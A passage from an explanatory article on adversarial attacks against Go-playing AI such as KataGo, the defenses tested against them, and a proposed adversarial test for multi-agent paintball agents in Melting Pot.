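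KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old attacker later won none of 50 games against an improved network that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

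Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own training on attack positions, which had continued for another year. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, the researchers built a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. These are the results against newly trained attackers, with the defenders using 65,536 visits per move:

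| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on attack positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 78% |

The defenses did increase the compute needed for attacks. Against the defender from the nine rounds, for example, a separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against an attacker that had stopped learning also took fairly little compute. However, each defense protected against the attacks used in training but not reliably against new variants.

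In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two types of network layers and reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. They measured this on 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result doesn't show how well their program would resist a new attacker trained against it. The stronger KataGo networks released in March and April 2026 are newer than any that these studies attacked.

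Go has no teams, and a hidden weakness may matter less in a game where three other players can help. But ordinary test scores can miss such weaknesses in other games too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic (2026)* compared programs that play a card game. Some were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them. This gap is less certain than the Go results, because the study trained only one such opponent for each program.

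Melting Pot's exploiters already train against fixed bots. For an adversarial paintball test, researchers could reverse this by freezing four focal agents and training a team to beat them. The exploiters often learned nothing in *King of the Hill*, so a failed attack would not prove that the agents had no weakness. To make the attack easier to learn, researchers could train the team against early versions of the focal agents first, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, using the copies that Agapiou and colleagues saved during training.

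The researchers would then need to check whether the attackers had found a specific weakness or just become better at paintball. The V-MPO agents of 2021 easily beat the A3C zap bots. If a team of attackers beat the V-MPO agents but lost to the zap bots, it would probably have found a weakness in the agents that no existing test had revealed.
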